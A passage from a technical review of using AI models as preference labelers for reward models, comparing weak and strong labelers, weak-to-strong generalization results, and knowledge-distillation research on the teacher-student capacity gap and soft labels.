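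It also matters what the human labels cover. HH-RLHF has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Afzali and colleagues trained small labelers on different mixtures of the two. Each labeler then labeled the same balanced set to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. The policy's score was how often a gold reward model preferred its answer to that of the fine-tuned model before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. When the labeler's training data changed from an even mixture to 80% helpfulness, the policy's helpfulness score rose from 58.9% to 62.4%, but its harmlessness score fell from 57.1% to 52.2%.

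A small trained labeler may also fail on answers unlike those it learned from. Afzali and colleagues used online DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on its own new answers. The feedback came from two 0.5-billion-parameter models, a labeler trained with Tao and Li's method and a ready-made reward model.

| Dataset | Ready-made reward model | Tao and Li's method |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 85.3% | 56.3% |
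| Reddit summaries | 66.9% | 44.1% |

On the summaries, training with the small labeler made the policy worse. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the policy's answers and the dataset replies the labeler had learned from. Both feedback providers were the same size, so size can't explain the gap.

This may help explain why Tao and Li found little effect of labeler size while Guo and colleagues found a large one. Tao and Li's labelers only had to judge replies from the dataset they had trained on. Guo and colleagues' labelers were given no human labels beforehand and had to judge new answers throughout training, so they depended more on their general capability.

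### Repeating the experiment

Afzali and colleagues also repeated Tao and Li's main comparison, again using models trained on human labels as the labelers. OPT-125M provided the labels for OPT policies, and Qwen2.5-0.5B provided them for Qwen2.5 policies. Each figure is an average over four policies, which range from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters for OPT and from 1.5 to 14 billion for Qwen2.5.

| Dataset | Policies | Human labels | Weak labels |
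|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| Reddit summaries | OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% |

Weak labels did about as well as human ones in three of the four rows. The exception is summarization with OPT, where Tao and Li had found an advantage for weak labels. The rows are averages across policies, and the results differed between policies. For OPT-1.3B, the policy Tao and Li used to compare labelers, human labels did better on HH-RLHF, at 71.5% against 66.7%. These are single runs, and for the largest policies the results often varied by two to four points between parts of the test set.

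On HH-RLHF, OPT-125M matched a surprisingly low 52.1% of human labels and Qwen2.5-0.5B matched 52.6%, barely better than guessing. If the errors were random, these labels would carry about 5% of the signal of the human ones. Yet they trained equally good policies, possibly because the errors were even more concentrated on close pairs than in the original experiment.

It could also mean that the test is barely sensitive to label quality. The policies in the two columns had different starting points, because each had first been trained to imitate the replies its own labeler preferred. If the baseline for weak labels was worse, it was easier to beat. Afzali and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to the pairs on which a differently trained labeler was confident, so some changes in the labels do affect the scores. Still, because the labels were so close to random, the equal scores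 are weaker evidence that a small labeler is good enough.

### A loss in reward modeling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had found a clear cost of weak supervision. At OpenAI, they trained large models on the labels of much smaller ones to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

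$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on true labels}-\text{small model}}$$

Each term is an accuracy. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 62% when trained on weak labels and 80% when trained on true ones, PGR is 10%.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues used human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. A small model learned from half of the comparisons and then produced soft labels for the other half. Large reward models trained on those labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the small and large models were fairly close in size.

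Part of the loss came from the large model learning to copy the small model's errors. When the large model was much bigger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires true labels, raised PGR by about five percentage points. Training the large model beforehand to write the replies in the comparison data, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points. With both changes, PGR reached 30 to 40%.

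Tao and Li reply that human preferences are noisy, so accuracy on a test set of human labels is a questionable measure. They argue that the quality of the trained policy's answers is what matters for alignment. Burns and colleagues couldn't measure that because they didn't use their reward models to train a policy.

The objection about noise is only partly convincing. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

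$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

Every difference between two accuracies shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, so PGR stays the same. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the scores of 60%, 62% and 80% become 55%, 56% and 65%, and PGR is still 10%. So random noise can't produce a low PGR, though it makes PGR harder to measure. Systematic errors in the labels could produce a low PGR. If annotators favored a certain style, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favor it too, and would score higher on the test set without judging quality any better.

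PGR also doesn't show how large the gap is, and recovering little of a small gap may barely harm a policy. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 8 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 or 1.7 billion, using six datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. On new pairs from the same dataset, these reward models scored only 1.01 percentage points lower on average than those trained on the original labels. PGR ranged from below −80% to about 1,000%, because the gap was sometimes so small that dividing by it made the result almost meaningless.

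On pairs from other datasets, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points to the weak labels. The rest would have remained even with the original labels, because the datasets differ in their prompts, replies and standards. A developer with such data would gain more from labels that cover the right situations than from a larger labeler.

A more recent experiment at Anthropic again found a low PGR with standard methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model to label preferences for Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents could have their predictions scored any number of times, which may have inflated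 the result, but their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems.

Several of the agents' methods used the larger model's knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One compared the weak labels with the larger model's untrained preferences to estimate where the small model was likely to be wrong. It recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues then tried it on helpfulness preferences with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, where it gained only half a point, within the margin of error. The base model's preferences on those comparisons were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers had only asked it to choose between A and B without any reasoning.

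## Distillation studies in which a larger teacher made a worse student

Lee and colleagues suspected that some of a labeler's knowledge is lost when a reward model learns from its labels. Research on knowledge distillation gives this some support. In several experiments, a small model learned less from a large, accurate model than from a smaller, less accurate one. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

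### How a student copies a teacher's probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a usually larger model, the teacher. An image classifier normally learns from labels such as "cat", but a teacher gives a probability to every class, and its probabilities for the wrong classes are informative too. For a picture of a cat, a good teacher gives "dog" a higher probability than "airplane", because a cat looks more like a dog.

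The classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, write the conversion and the student's loss as

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_k \tilde p_k^{\,t}\log \tilde p_k^{\,s}$$

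Here $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $\tilde p_k^{\,t}$ and $\tilde p_k^{\,s}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the ordinary loss on the true labels, and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even, which would also make the updates smaller, so the factor $\tau^2$ compensates.

Suppose a teacher gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for airplane. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the difference between dog and airplane barely affects the loss. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. A student with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 at the same temperature. Its distillation loss is 16.2, and would reach its minimum of 15.2 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training raises the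 student's cat score, lowers its airplane score and leaves its dog score almost unchanged. Training on the label "cat" alone would have lowered the dog score more than the airplane score, because dog was the student's most likely wrong answer.

### More accurate teachers, less accurate students

Cho and Hariharan kept the student fixed and changed the teacher, using CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes). The CIFAR teachers in the table have as many layers as the student but are wider.

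| Dataset and student | Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.17 million parameters | no teacher | – | 8.75% |
| | 0.17 million | 8.75% | 8.18% |
| | 0.69 million | 6.27% | 7.61% |
| | 1.55 million | 5.34% | 7.68% |
| | 2.74 million | 4.96% | 7.73% |
| | 6.17 million | 4.53% | 7.93% |
| | 10.96 million | 4.41% | 8.03% |
| ImageNet, 11.7 million parameters | no teacher | – | 30.24% |
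| | 11.7 million | 30.24% | 30.57% |
| | 21.8 million | 26.70% | 30.79% |
| | 25.6 million | 23.85% | 30.95% |

On CIFAR-10, every teacher in the table improved the student, but the one that helped most was only four times the student's size. The largest teacher produced less than two-thirds as much improvement. On ImageNet, the student did slightly worse with every teacher than when trained on the labels alone, and it did worst with the most accurate teacher.

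The effects are small, and the CIFAR results are averages of five runs with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the overall trend is better evidence than the difference between neighboring rows. When Cho and Hariharan made the teachers deeper instead of wider, the student's error rose and fell irregularly.

Large teachers are very confident, so one possible explanation was that their probabilities resemble bare labels and contain little extra information. But raising the temperature to 20, which spreads the probabilities out, didn't help on ImageNet. The two remaining hypotheses were that the student copied the large teacher well but this didn't make it more accurate, or that the student was too small to copy the teacher.

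To decide between them, Cho and Hariharan counted how often the student and the teacher chose different classes. On new CIFAR images, the student in the table disagreed with the 1.55-million-parameter teacher 6.32% of the time and with the largest teacher 7.01% of the time. A slightly bigger student showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, the distillation loss on new images also tended to be higher with larger teachers. They concluded that the student lacked the capacity to copy a large teacher.

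The measurements support this only in part. On the training images, the small CIFAR student disagreed with the largest teacher about as often as with the 1.55-million-parameter one (1.69% against 1.70%). So it could reproduce the large teacher's choices on images it had trained on, but it was worse at predicting them on new ones. It may have had more trouble generalizing from the teacher's answers than fitting them.

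### Stopping early and teaching in stages

On ImageNet, distillation improved the student at first and hurt it later in training. Cho and Hariharan suggest that the student was too small to fit both the teacher and the true labels. When they stopped distillation partway and finished training on the labels alone, the student's error fell to between 29.0% and 29.5%, lower than without a teacher. Even then, larger teachers produced slightly worse students.

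Shortening the teacher's training worked better. Training the largest CIFAR teacher for 65 passes through the data instead of 200 raised its error from 4.41% to 5.27%, but the student's error fell from 8.03% to 7.48%, lower than with any fully trained teacher in the table. The teacher's parameter count hadn't changed, so it can't have caused the problem alone.

Another idea is to distill the large teacher into a medium-sized model and then distill that model into the student. When Cho and Hariharan tried this, the student's error was 8.04%, about the same as when it learned directly from the large teacher and worse than the 7.61% it reached with an independently trained medium-sized teacher. Other researchers had better results with such intermediate models, called teacher assistants. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (Son, Na and colleagues, 2020)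 cites a chain from a ten-layer network through eight-, six- and four-layer networks to a two-layer student. The student classified 45.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 41.1% when it learned from the labels alone.

Son and colleagues argue that errors accumulate along a chain of models because each model passes on its mistakes. When they had each model learn from all the larger ones, the student reached 48.9%. In a more recent variant, which *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on, the student starts with a weaker teacher and moves to stronger ones as it improves.

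### Why an intermediate teacher can be best

A larger teacher usually makes fewer mistakes, but the student may make more mistakes in copying it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, express this trade-off as a bound on the student's error $r(f_S)$:

$$r(f_S)-r(f)\;\le\;\epsilon_T+\epsilon_G+\text{estimation error}$$

The bound on the student's error includes $r(f)$, the error of the true labeling rule, and an estimation error from having limited data. It also includes $\epsilon_T$, which comes from the teacher's own limitations and falls as the teacher grows, and $\epsilon_G$, which comes from the mismatch between teacher and student and rises as the teacher grows. Once $\epsilon_G$ rises faster than $\epsilon_T$ falls, a larger teacher makes the bound worse. This doesn't prove that the student gets worse, because its actual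 error can lie below the bound.

Zhang and colleagues also distilled the two standard sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, into students of three, four and six layers. The larger BERT scored 88.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the smaller one scored 86.7. The six-layer student did better with the larger teacher (85.1 against 84.5), but the four-layer student (83.2 against 83.4) and the three-layer student (82.0 against 82.5) did slightly worse. When the researchers gave the three-layer student extra parameters, only some of which were active at a time, it also did better with the larger teacher. The differences are small but depend on the student's capacity, as the theory predicts.

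*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a stylized model to show how a better teacher can make a student worse. In the model, the truth is a sum of separate components. The student can represent only some of them, and the teacher's coefficients have a limited total size. Suppose the truth has three components, each with a coefficient of 2, and the student can represent the first two. A teacher that also represents only those two gets both coefficients right. The student copies them, and its error, the distance between its coefficients and the true ones, is 2.00.

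Suppose the teacher's limit is 2.83, the size of two coefficients of 2. A teacher that represents all three components must then shrink each coefficient to 1.63. The teacher's error falls from 2.00 to 0.64, but the student can copy only two of the shrunken coefficients, so the student's error rises to 2.07. The limit causes all of the harm, because without it the third component would neither help nor hurt the student.

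*Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the capacity gap to confidence. Larger networks tend to have larger logits, which make their probabilities more extreme, and a small student may struggle to match them. In most of the model pairs tested, students that learned the overall size of the teacher's logits along with the true labels did worse than students that learned only the labels. Rescaling the teacher's and the student's logits to a common size, so that the student copied only their relative values, worked better than ordinary distillation. Raising the temperature doesn't have this effect, because it divides both sets of logits by the same number and the student still has to match the teacher's confidence. With rescaling and a 50-layer teacher, the ImageNet student that Cho and Hariharan had used reached an error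 of 27.0%.

### A scaling law for teachers and students

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, later measured the capacity gap in language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of ordinary web text by copying the teacher's full probability distribution. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy loss on real text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They fitted this relation to the results:

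$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. The other letters are positive constants estimated from the data. The formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

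The long term after $L_T$ is the student's shortfall in copying the teacher. Its last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more text. Its other two factors grow as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the shortfall. In an invented example, if the teacher's loss falls from 2.40 to 2.30 and the shortfall grows from 0.20 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.60 to 2.65. The constant $d_1$ is the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$ at which the shortfall changes from one power law to another. Busbridge and colleagues interpret it as the point where the teacher becomes a stronger learner than the student.

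The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot of training produce equally good students if the two teachers have the same loss. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning ability and treat a gap in size as a special case. In a small synthetic task, they kept the teacher's size constant and gave it more training data. Its student got worse once the data passed a certain amount, much as Cho and Hariharan's students had with fully trained teachers.

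The larger the student, the lower the ideal teacher's loss, so larger students benefit from better teachers. Distillation can beat ordinary training when there is a modest amount of text, but ordinary training always catches up given enough text or computing power, and it does better if the teacher isn't well matched to the student. Training the student directly is more efficient if a developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher too.

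*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a larger teacher takes more compute to run, which leaves less of a fixed budget for training the student. It also notes that these results concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure whether the law holds when a student learns from text the teacher wrote instead of from the teacher's full probabilities.

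Results from 2026 are mixed on whether larger teachers help. In *TESSERA v2* (2026), which presents models for analyzing satellite data, a student of fixed size scored 0.563 with a 500-million-parameter teacher, 0.584 with one of 1 billion and 0.593 with one of 2 billion. This is compatible with the scaling law if even the largest teacher wasn't yet too good for the student. *KDFP* (2026), which presents a distillation method for language models, found little benefit from a teacher of 6.9 billion parameters. It attributes this to the teacher's internal representations, which were twice as wide as the student's. Preference training wouldn't have that problem, because a reward model is trained only on the labeler's verdicts.

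### What the teacher itself doesn't know

Cho and Hariharan favored the explanation that their students couldn't copy well, but successful copying can fail too. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyzed a teacher that is missing part of the truth. In their mathematical model, a hidden factor affects the correct answers, but the teacher can't represent it. The student learns only from the teacher. They define each error as half the average squared difference between two outputs and derive

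$$E_{\mathrm{true}}-E_{\mathrm{copy}}=E_{\mathrm{teacher}}+\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

The correct output is $t_0$, the teacher's output is $t$ and the student's output is $s$. $E_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the student's error against the correct output, $E_{\mathrm{copy}}$ is the student's error against the teacher's output, and $E_{\mathrm{teacher}}$ is the teacher's error against the correct output. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, $t-s$ is zero and $E_{\mathrm{true}}$ equals $E_{\mathrm{teacher}}$.

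Hara and Hino prove that as the hidden factor gets stronger, the copying error stays the same at every point in training, but the true error keeps rising, and rises faster when the truth is more complex. A developer who watched only the distillation loss could not tell a good teacher from one with a serious blind spot. The model is highly simplified, but the same problem applies directly to preference labels. If a labeler were biased toward long summaries, a reward model that perfectly reproduced their labels would have a low loss but would also reproduce all of their bias.

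A larger student may help if the current one can't copy the teacher. But if the teacher is wrong, a larger student will copy its mistakes more closely, so the developer needs a better teacher.

### Strong reasoners as teachers

Language models often learn from a teacher's written solutions instead of its probabilities. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 72 billion parameters write step-by-step solutions to up to 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained students of different sizes on one set of solutions or the other and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests.

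| Student (Qwen2.5) | Score with the 3-billion-parameter teacher | Score with the 72-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The two smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, and the two largest gained more than six points from the larger one. Long solutions, with many detours and checks, also hurt small students and helped large ones. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 when one-fifth of its training solutions came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one, well above its score with either teacher alone. Small models specialized in mathematics had less difficulty learning from a strong teacher, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models usually lack the mathematical knowledge to follow one.

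*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran these experiments and compared the students' scores before and after distillation. In most cases, training on either teacher's solutions made the student worse, so the original study had mostly compared how much worse each teacher made it. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the style of the solutions but removes a strong teacher's main advantage, its ability to solve more problems.

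Kajitsuka and colleagues then used reasoning tasks on which the students had more to learn, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Comparing teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, they saw signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation helped. But these were single runs on small test sets, and when they repeated four representative tasks with different random seeds, no clear capacity gap remained. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from providing more correct solutions, not from better reasoning in each one.

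### From full distributions to labels on pairs

A reward model trained on soft labels is a student in the same sense. If $p$ is the labeler's probability that the first answer is better and $d$ is the reward model's score for that answer minus its score for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is the distillation loss with two classes, a temperature of 1 and no true labels, but the teacher passes on far less information. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces 50,000 probabilities at every position, or five million for a 100-token summary. A preference label contains one number for two summaries, or a single bit if it only records which one the teacher preferred. One-bit labels for the roughly 92,000 comparisons in Google's dataset would fit into 11.5 kilobytes.

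The confidence problem also changes with only two classes. Guo, Chen and colleagues improved distillation by having students copy the relative values of the logits and not their overall size. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters. Its sign shows which answer the labeler preferred, and its size shows how confident the labeler was. Removing the size leaves only the choice, with no information about how classes relate, such as that a cat resembles a dog more than an airplane. Explanations of the capacity gap that depend on those relations therefore don't apply to preference labels.

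A one-bit label can still be hard to predict. Suppose a large labeler rejects a summary of the landlord post because it subtly misstates who owes the deposit. To predict such labels on new posts, the reward model has to detect similar errors. If it can detect only length and fluency, the label will be indistinguishable from noise.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) describes this limit for a student that learns yes-or-no labels. In its simplified model, the student has yet to learn the difference between the teacher's knowledge and its own starting point. A student with enough capacity learns the part of this difference that the training examples reveal, while a small student learns only as much of that part as it can represent. A better labeler therefore helps a small reward model only if the labeler's better judgments depend on distinctions the reward model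 can make.

Google's 2023 results partly fit this account. The extra-small reward model agreed with people less often than the PaLM 2 L labels it learned from did, so it may have lacked the capacity to learn part of L's advantage. But it was still more accurate when trained on L's labels than on XS's, so this wasn't the capacity gap Cho and Hariharan found, in which a larger teacher produced a worse student.

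In Google DeepMind's follow-up, an extra-small policy improved far more with direct feedback from L than from XS, so the policy wasn't too small to learn from L. If capacity limited the gains in the first test, it was the reward model's capacity, though the reward model's staleness could have limited them instead.

Limited student capacity is a poor explanation for Tao and Li's results. Their policy was ten times the size of the smallest labeler and learned directly from the labels, yet it gained nothing from a much larger trained labeler. The smallest labeler's mistakes were mostly on close pairs, from which a student of any size can learn little. GPT-4's worse result looks like a capacity gap, but it could also be because GPT-4 wasn't trained on the human labels. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the students were larger than their teachers, so a lack of student capacity can't explain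 the poor results in reward modeling.

A direct test would vary the size of both the student and the labeler. If the student's capacity is the limit, a large reward model should gain more than a small one from switching to a better labeler, as the larger BERT and Qwen students did. Neither Google's 2023 test nor Tao and Li's comparison of labelers varied both. It would also help to measure how often each reward model agrees with its own labeler on new pairs. Low agreement would suggest that the student can't copy its teacher. If agreement is high and the policy still doesn't improve, the cause must be the labels, the pairs or a later stage of training.

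## Soft labels and what a student can learn from them

Two labelers can choose the same answer in every pair and still train different reward models, because a soft label also records how sure the labeler was. Label entropy measures this uncertainty. If a labeler gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A label of 0.5, which expresses no preference, has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label of 0 or 1 has none. The landlord pair's label of 0.6 has 0.97 bits, almost as much as a label of 0.5. A label of 0.95 has 0.29 bits.

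The two labels lead to very different scores. The reward model's cross-entropy loss depends on $d$, the first answer's score minus the second's. Training pushes $d$ in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d}=p-\sigma(d)$$

This is the label minus the reward model's predicted probability. The push falls to zero when the two are equal, at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

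| Label | Entropy | Push when the scores are equal | Push at a gap of 2.94 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.45 | 0 | 2.94 |
| 1 (bare choice) | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.05 | never |

With a bare choice, $p$ is 1 and $\sigma(d)$ is always below 1, so the push never reaches zero, and at a gap of 5 it is still 0.007. The gap stops growing only when training ends or when other pairs push against it.

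A more confident labeler therefore drives scores further apart even if its choices are no better. This helps the student only if the confidence is justified.

### How a teacher's size changes its probabilities

A larger teacher might rank the possible answers differently from a smaller one, or rank them the same way with more confidence. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) looks for both differences in image classifiers. "Dark knowledge" commonly means the information in a teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

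Researchers measured how much a teacher's probabilities varied across similar wrong classes for several kinds of picture, such as oak, willow, pine and palm for a picture of a maple. On CIFAR-100, the average standard deviation was 0.025 for a small teacher, 0.010 for a larger one and 0.008 for the largest. Larger teachers put nearly all their probability on the right class and distinguished less between the wrong ones.

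Teachers of different sizes ranked the wrong classes in nearly the same order. The researchers compared each teacher's ranking with an expected order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The three teachers scored 0.643, 0.657 and 0.647. The expected orders came from the teachers' own average predictions, so this test is partly circular. But on images of digits, where the orders came from earlier research, small and large teachers also scored almost the same, at about 0.96. On CIFAR-10, when a smaller teacher ranked one class as closer to the right answer than another, a larger teacher ranked them the same way about 87.5% of the time.

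If larger teachers rank the wrong classes in the same order as smaller ones, but with probabilities too close together, rescaling those probabilities should make them good teachers again. Li and colleagues chose a temperature for each picture that spread the wrong-class probabilities as widely as possible, and divided the right class's logit by a slightly higher temperature. Averaged over twelve combinations of dataset and student, the students' accuracy was 60.5% without a teacher, 62.5% with a small teacher, 61.6% with a large one and 64.0% with the rescaled large one. The rescaling added no information, so the large teacher's original outputs must already have contained what the students needed.

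Only part of this applies to preference labels, because they compare two answers and have no set of wrong classes to rank. They can also be overconfident, which a single temperature can reduce. For example, a temperature of 3 divides the log-odds of a 0.95 label by 3, which lowers the label to 0.73 without changing which answer is preferred.

In preference labeling, a labeler's size can affect both which response it picks and how confident it is. Google's PaLM 2 labelers of different sizes didn't all pick the same winners, although position bias was probably a large part of the reason.

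### When confidence is worth copying

Suppose 60% of people would prefer summary A to summary B, and a dataset contains many pairs like this one, each labeled by one person. A reward model that scores A 0.41 higher than B already predicts the right probability. Each label for A pushes that gap up with a gradient of 0.4, and each label for B pushes it down with a gradient of 0.6. These gradients cancel on average, but each label still moves the model. With a soft label of 0.6, the gradient is zero on every such pair.

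In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) use this idea to explain why distillation works. They treat a teacher's probabilities as estimates of the true ones, and prove that a loss computed from the true probabilities varies no more between samples than one computed from single labels, and usually less. In a two-class test with known probabilities, a student trained on those probabilities was clearly more accurate than one trained on single labels when there were few examples, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

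Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* that when a student trains on the true probabilities, the gradients from all examples can reach zero at the same time. The proof assumes that the student can represent those probabilities, which a small reward model may not be able to do.

An AI labeler's bare choices are worse than people's at showing how strong a preference is. When people disagree 60 to 40, their labels are mixed, which keeps the gap near 0.41. An AI labeler that rounds its 0.6 up to "A" does so on every similar pair, so the gap keeps growing as if the preference were certain. Standard DPO has this problem whenever the labeler is consistent, because DPO uses only choices.

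Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the resulting error as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p_t^{\top}\ell\big]+c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p_t-p^*\|\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the student's average loss on $N$ examples with the teacher's labels, and $R$ is its true expected loss. The teacher's probabilities are $p_t$, the true ones are $p^*$, $\ell$ lists the student's loss under each possible label, $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance and $c$ is a constant. More examples shrink the first term but do not change the second, which depends on how far $p_t$ is from $p^*$.

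If the true probability for the landlord pair is 0.6, an estimate from $n$ people's choices has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$. A labeler that always outputs 0.65 has a squared error of 0.0025, the same as asking 96 people. One that always outputs 0.95 picks the same winner, but its squared error is about 0.12, roughly the same as asking two people.

This could explain the capacity gap without assuming any limit on what the student can copy. Menon and colleagues trained an eight-layer student on CIFAR-100 with teachers of 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their outputs became worse estimates of the true probabilities. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) calls raising a teacher's accuracy and improving its estimates of the true probabilities "two different tasks".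 This explanation applies equally to two-way preferences, unlike those based on resemblance between classes.

Morad and colleagues tested the idea with Bayesian teachers, which account for uncertainty about their own parameters and usually give better probability estimates. Students of these teachers were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, and their training was up to 30% less noisy.

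A teacher can help even if it is no better than its student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), Lu and Liu trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. A teacher with the same size and training, differing only in its random seed, improved the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.5% relative to ordinary training. A teacher's probabilities can help because real text shows only one of the words that could have come next.

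Stronger teachers helped more, but only up to a point. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the gain fell from 4.3% with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to 3.5% with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter teacher had given a 4.3% gain after only 30 billion tokens of training. These gains are relative to a baseline of about 40%, so the largest difference is roughly 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The weakest teachers worked best when they supplied about 20% of the student's training loss, while the strongest usually worked best at 60% or more.

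### Uncertainty without information

A label can be uncertain without giving the student any extra information. Label smoothing, a common training trick, mixes the correct label with an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}}=y_k(1-\alpha)+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, label smoothing gives the winner of every comparison a target of 0.95. Each label has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but a student can still learn only which answer won from it. The smoothing does stop the reward model from widening the gap between the two answers' rewards beyond 2.94.

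Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing makes a network better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, it cut calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024. But it also made networks worse teachers. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. When smoothing replaced another regularization method, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but its student's rose to 0.91%.

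Müller and colleagues attribute this to lost information. Smoothing pulls all examples of a class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class, so the teacher's output no longer reflects that one picture of a cat looks more like a dog than another does.

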